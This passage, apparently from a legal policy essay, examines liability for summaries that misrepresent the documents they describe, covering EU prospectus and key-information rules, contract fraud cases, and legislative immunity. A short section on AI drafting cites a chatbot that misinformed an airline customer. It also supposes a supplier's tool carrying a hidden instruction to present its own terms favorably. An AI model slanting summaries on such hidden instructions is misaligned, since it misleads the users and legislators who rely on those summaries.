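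Judges could usually tell from the text whether a provision belonged on the list, so there should be fewer lawsuits than under a general duty to disclose everything important. But a drafter could still hide other kinds of harm, such as a definition that extends a luxury tax to heating oil. The descriptions would also need to cover how provisions work together. For example, "Clause 11 suspends appeals during emergency periods" would still mislead legislators unless the agency added that it can declare an emergency whenever it likes.

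## Liability for a summary that departs from the text

Striking out a hidden provision takes away the drafter's gain but usually imposes no further penalty. Liability can make the expected loss from hiding a provision greater than the expected gain, depending on who can sue, what they have to prove and how much the drafter pays. The closest existing examples come from investment law, which requires companies to summarize their own documents for buyers.

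### Summaries for investors

A company that offers shares or bonds to the public in the European Union normally has to publish a *prospectus*, a long document about the company, the investment and its risks. The Prospectus Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129*, requires most prospectuses to include a summary, normally of no more than seven pages.

Under Article 11, nobody is liable "solely on the basis of the summary" unless it is "misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, when read together with the other parts of the ...", or, read the same way, doesn't provide key information to help investors decide whether to invest.

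The words "read together" in Article 11 are ambiguous when a summary leaves something out. Suppose a company can stop paying interest on its bonds whenever it likes, and discloses this on page 180 of the prospectus but not in the summary. The company is liable if the test is whether the summary is misleading when compared with page 180, but not if the test is whether an investor who read both would have had the information. The first reading seems better, because under the second a company could leave almost anything out of the summary as long as it appeared somewhere in the prospectus.

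The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, came closer to the second reading in *DeMaria v. Andersen* (2003). An electronic prospectus had inaccurately summarized material from the printed one. The investors lost, partly because the documents taken together would not have misled a reasonable investor about what was being sold.

The rules are stricter for some products sold to ordinary investors, such as life insurance whose payout depends on the markets. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014) requires the company that creates such a product to write a *key information document* of up to three pages. The company can be liable if this document is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the binding contract documents, or if it doesn't meet the requirements of Article 8, which include stating the largest possible loss, the total costs and any penalty for withdrawing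 early.

A company that leaves out the withdrawal penalty can therefore be liable even if the contract states it in full. If the harmful term isn't on the list, the investor has to show that omitting it made the document misleading.

| | Prospectus summary | Key information document |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for comparison | Rest of the prospectus | Binding contract documents and a list of required contents |
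| When an omission counts | Key information is missing when the summary and prospectus are read together | A required item is missing, or the omission makes the document misleading |
| What the investor must prove | Depends on national law | A loss from relying on the document |
| Whether a contract can exclude liability | Depends on national law | No |

National laws on prospectus liability vary. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, surveyed them for its *Technical advice concerning civil prospectus liability* (2025). In 25 countries an investor can win by showing negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Five countries apply strict liability, which requires no fault, and some use both standards. Investors usually have to prove that the misstatement caused their loss and how large the loss was.

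In Austria, investors must show that they relied on specific information in the prospectus, according to ESMA's *Civil liability regimes in EEA Member States* (2025). Unless the wrongdoing was intentional, they can recover no more than the purchase price plus fees and interest. They must sue within ten years of the end of the offer.

Anyone who never read the summary will have trouble proving that they relied on it. American law makes reliance easier to prove for some buyers of securities. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15, § 77k*, those who bought after the company published a later earnings statement must prove that they relied on the registration statement, the official filing that includes the prospectus, but they do not have to prove that they read it. A buyer might, for example, have followed an adviser who had read it.

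### How often anyone pays

ESMA found considerable case law on prospectuses in Austria, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, but didn't count how many of the cases were about summaries.

Regulators rarely punish anyone under the Prospectus Regulation. They imposed 12 sanctions and other measures in 2024, down from 40 in 2022, according to ESMA's *Annual Sanctions Report 2025* (2025). The fines came to about €1.2 million, including a single Belgian fine of €1 million for breaching the duty to publish a prospectus. ESMA doesn't list the article on summaries among those most often enforced. Prospectus cases made up about 1% of the 975 measures in ESMA's *Sanctions and measures imposed in Member States in 2024* (2025), which doesn't cover key information documents.

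These numbers may be low because regulators approve a prospectus before the company publishes it, and can have a poor summary corrected then. They may also be low because regulators seldom look for misleading summaries afterwards. Luxembourg, Ireland and Sweden approved the most prospectuses in 2024, and none of them has punished anyone under the regulation since 2020.

### Hiding a clause in a contract

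In contract law, people who sign a document are normally bound by it whether or not they read it. This rule, known as the *duty to read*, helps a drafter who hides a clause, but it has an exception for fraud.

John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job at the retailer Dayton-Hudson in 1982. The company offered him $38,000 if he signed a release giving up any claims against it. Hand retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings and paragraphs, but added an exception for "claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". He took this version to a meeting, where he and a company official signed it. He then sued on both grounds.

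In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), the Sixth Circuit found that Hand had committed fraud by not telling the company that he had changed the release it was signing. Hand admitted that he had meant to "turn the tables" on the company. It didn't matter that the company's official hadn't read the release, because Hand had designed it to look like the original. The court *reformed* the release, meaning that it rewrote the document to say what the company thought it was signing, and Hand lost his claims.

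Nobody wrote a summary in this case, but the company's original draft had the same effect. Because of it, the official thought he knew what the release said, and Hand took advantage of that.

The remedy was unusually strong. Courts normally reform a contract only when both sides made the same mistake. Michigan law, which applied here, also allows reformation when one side is mistaken and the other has acted fraudulently, but requires clear and convincing evidence. One of the three judges doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to hold Hand to the company's version, but would have had no difficulty canceling the release and letting the company recover its $38,000.

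The court relied partly on *Holbeck v. Williamson*, a Michigan land-sale case from 1931 that is closer to a misleading summary. The seller promised to pay "the 1928 land tax", choosing those words to exclude a highway tax the buyer didn't know about. The promise was literally accurate, but the court found the seller had deliberately led the buyer to believe it covered all the taxes. The water agency's phrase "makes related changes to appeals" misleads in much the same way.

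People who are misled about a contract don't always win in court. Debourah Mattatall signed a settlement that, read literally, gave up her claims against Transdermal, the company that had bought her business. Transdermal's lawyer had told her the opposite. In 2014 a Michigan federal court enforced the text, although it thought it was "not logical" that she would have meant to give up those claims, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *Release of Claims Means Exactly What It Says*. The settlement also had a clause saying that it replaced all earlier understandings. An appeals court later revived her case because it found the release ambiguous, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *In Reversal of Fortune, Court of Appeals Finds Ambiguity*, so a more carefully drafted release might have left her without that argument.

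Hand was also easy to catch because he admitted what he had done and the company could compare the two versions. Most drafters of misleading summaries will say they were trying to be brief.

### Why these rules don't carry over to legislation

Legislators and their staff are mostly immune from lawsuits over their legislative work. In the United States, this protection comes from the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), the Supreme Court applied it to members of Congress and staff who had prepared a committee report. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court decided that it doesn't cover press releases. The immunity therefore protects a committee staffer who deliberately leaves a clause out of a report, but not a press officer who unknowingly repeats the omission in a press release. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings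 in Parliament.

There are good reasons for this immunity. Without it, the losing side in any vote could sue the winners over how they described the bill, and rich opponents could frighten legislators out of proposing bills.

Even if immunity didn't protect the water agency, hardly anyone could win a case against it. Investment law compensates a buyer who relied on a misleading document and lost money. A legislator who voted for the water-plant bill relied on the summary but lost nothing, and the neighbors who lost their right to appeal probably never saw it.

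The neighbors would also have to prove that an honest summary would have changed the result. That might be possible for a bill that passed by one vote, as the 2025 budget bill did. But if the water-plant bill had passed by 40 votes, the neighbors would need to show that at least 20 legislators would have switched sides.

The harm may also come years after the vote. If the agency first used clause 11 eight years later, the official who wrote the summary might have retired, and a ten-year limit like Austria's would leave the neighbors two years to sue. If they won, taxpayers, including the neighbors, would pay the damages.

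### Signed certificates and professional discipline

Legislatures could borrow a different part of the Prospectus Regulation. The people responsible for a prospectus must put their names in it and declare that, to the best of their knowledge, it "makes no omission likely to affect its import". The head of the water agency could sign a similar statement about the summary of a bill:

> I have read the bill. To the best of my knowledge, this summary describes every provision that creates a crime, removes a right or limits appeals, including the combined effect of provisions that work together.

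With a certificate like this, leaving a provision out of the summary can make the official's signed statement false. A legislator can't verify the certificate before the vote without reading the bill, but once someone finds clause 11, the agency can't say it never promised a complete summary. The certificate would also help show intent, because the official would have had to think about appeals before signing.

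British ministers already sign a similar statement about human rights. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, the minister in charge of a bill must state in writing either that it is compatible with the rights the act protects or that the government wants to go ahead with it anyway.

The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" weakens the certificate, because an official who hasn't studied the bill can honestly sign it. This is why the certificate above begins with "I have read the bill". A minister might still pass the job to a junior official who signs whatever the department provides.

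A certificate also needs a penalty behind it. Professional discipline is the obvious choice, because it doesn't require a buyer or a financial loss. Britain's Civil Service Code already forbids officials to deceive or knowingly mislead Parliament, and American lawyers can lose their licenses for dishonesty. But a department is a poor judge of its own officials, particularly if a senior official or the minister wanted the vague wording. An outside body would be more credible, but it would need to be independent of ministers, or a new government could use it to punish officials who served the last one.

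### When a model writes both documents

A language model can't be sued or disciplined. Under current law, responsibility generally falls on the person or organization that adopts its work.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow this. The airline argued that the customer should have checked the policy and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded the customer about C$650. This was a small claim and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the chatbot's answer closely resembles a summary that departs from its source text.

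The same approach would make a company liable for an AI-written prospectus. Austrian law holds the company liable for its own negligence and that of its staff or "other persons" whose services it used. A model isn't a person, but publishing its summary unchecked would probably count as the company's own negligence.

Fraud would be much harder to prove when a model drafts the contract. Hand knew what he had changed, but a manager who asks a model for a contract and a summary may not know that the contract contains a harmful term, so there may be nobody who intended to deceive. Courts sometimes treat recklessness as fraud, and a manager who never opened the contract might count as reckless. But if fraud is the only basis for liability, companies that use AI to draft contracts have a reason not to look closely at what they publish. A negligence rule avoids this because liability depends on what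 the manager should have checked.

In a legislature, there may be nobody to sue. Immunity protects the member and the staffer, and the neighbors have no contract with the company that supplied the model. AI suppliers usually limit their liability in their standard terms and tell customers to check the output. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost right of appeal.

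When a legislature buys a drafting tool, it could ask the supplier to agree to keep a record of every instruction and draft, disclose any instructions that users can't see, and report how often the tool omits important provisions in tests. The records would be especially useful because they would show whether a staffer had asked for ten summaries and picked the one that left out clause 11. They would also contain confidential advice, so the legislature would need rules about who could open them.

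For smaller buyers with no bargaining power, a statute could impose the same duties. Holding suppliers liable for every omission would make less sense, because the department knows what the bill is for and can read clause 11 before publishing the summary, while the supplier may never see either document. But the supplier should be liable for what only it controls, such as a hidden instruction to describe its own contract terms favorably.

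### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty deters a drafter only if it outweighs the chance of getting away with it. In the earlier model, with a gain of *G*, a loss of *L* and a chance *qd* of getting caught, hiding a provision stops being worthwhile when:

*L* > *G* × (1 − *qd*) / *qd*

If a hidden clause is worth $10 million to the drafter and the chance of getting caught is 6%, hiding it is unprofitable on average only if the loss from getting caught, *L*, exceeds $10 million × 0.94 / 0.06, or about $157 million.

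| Chance of getting caught | Loss needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 6% | 157 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 50% | 10 |

Ordinary compensation falls far short of this. If a company gains 10 at its customers' expense and has to pay back 10 when caught, it ends up where it started, so *L* is zero. Compensation deters more when the victims lose more than the company gains, but rarely 16 times more.

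Fines can also be too small to deter a breach. For key information documents, regulators must be able to fine a company up to at least €5 million or 3% of its annual turnover, or up to twice its profit from the breach. A fine of twice the profit deters a company only if it has at least an even chance of getting caught, because otherwise the expected fine is less than the profit. The €5 million limit is a better deterrent to small frauds. If the chance of getting caught is 6%, the expected fine is €300,000, which would deter a company from hiding any term worth less than that.

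These figures assume that everyone who is caught pays. If a court requires proof of intent and only half of those caught pay anything, the penalty has to double to about $313 million. Some drafters couldn't pay even the original $157 million. A salaried official doesn't have that much money, and a campaign committee may have shut down by the time anyone sues.

Raising the chance of getting caught is therefore usually more practical than further increasing the penalty. If a legislature used the multi-step software check on every bill, that chance might rise from 6% to about 25%, which would reduce the necessary penalty from 157 to 30.

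Employees could help too. The European Union requires its member states to protect workers who report their employer's breaches of the key-information rules. An official who saw a superior weaken the description of clause 11 would know more about the omission than any outside checker.

### Defensive drafting

Large penalties would also push an honest official to mention everything. If leaving out a minor provision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a penalty of 157, the expected penalty is about 0.016, which still outweighs the effort of writing one more sentence. The official would therefore include all 200 provisions in a bill, making the summary too long for anyone to finish.

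The EU's prospectus rules are meant to prevent this. Besides the page limit, a summary can list no more than 15 risks, and the prospectus can't include generic risks or ones that serve only as disclaimers. But a strict limit gives a dishonest drafter an excuse for omitting a harmful provision, because something always has to be left out. Requiring the summary to mention certain effects, as the key-information rules do, makes that excuse harder to use.

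Liability can also lead drafters to say too little. Many of those who answered ESMA's consultation said companies leave forecasts out of prospectuses because they fear lawsuits if the forecasts prove wrong. Of the 18 who answered the question, 14 wanted some protection for forecasts. The concern is reasonable, even though companies would like less liability anyway. If the Home Office could be punished for a wrong estimate of how many visas a rule change would affect, it would have another reason not to publish one.

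A legislature could protect officials from liability for honest estimates while still punishing those who knowingly leave out what a bill does. Officials can't know how many plants will apply for a license during an emergency period, but they can know that clause 11 suspends appeals.
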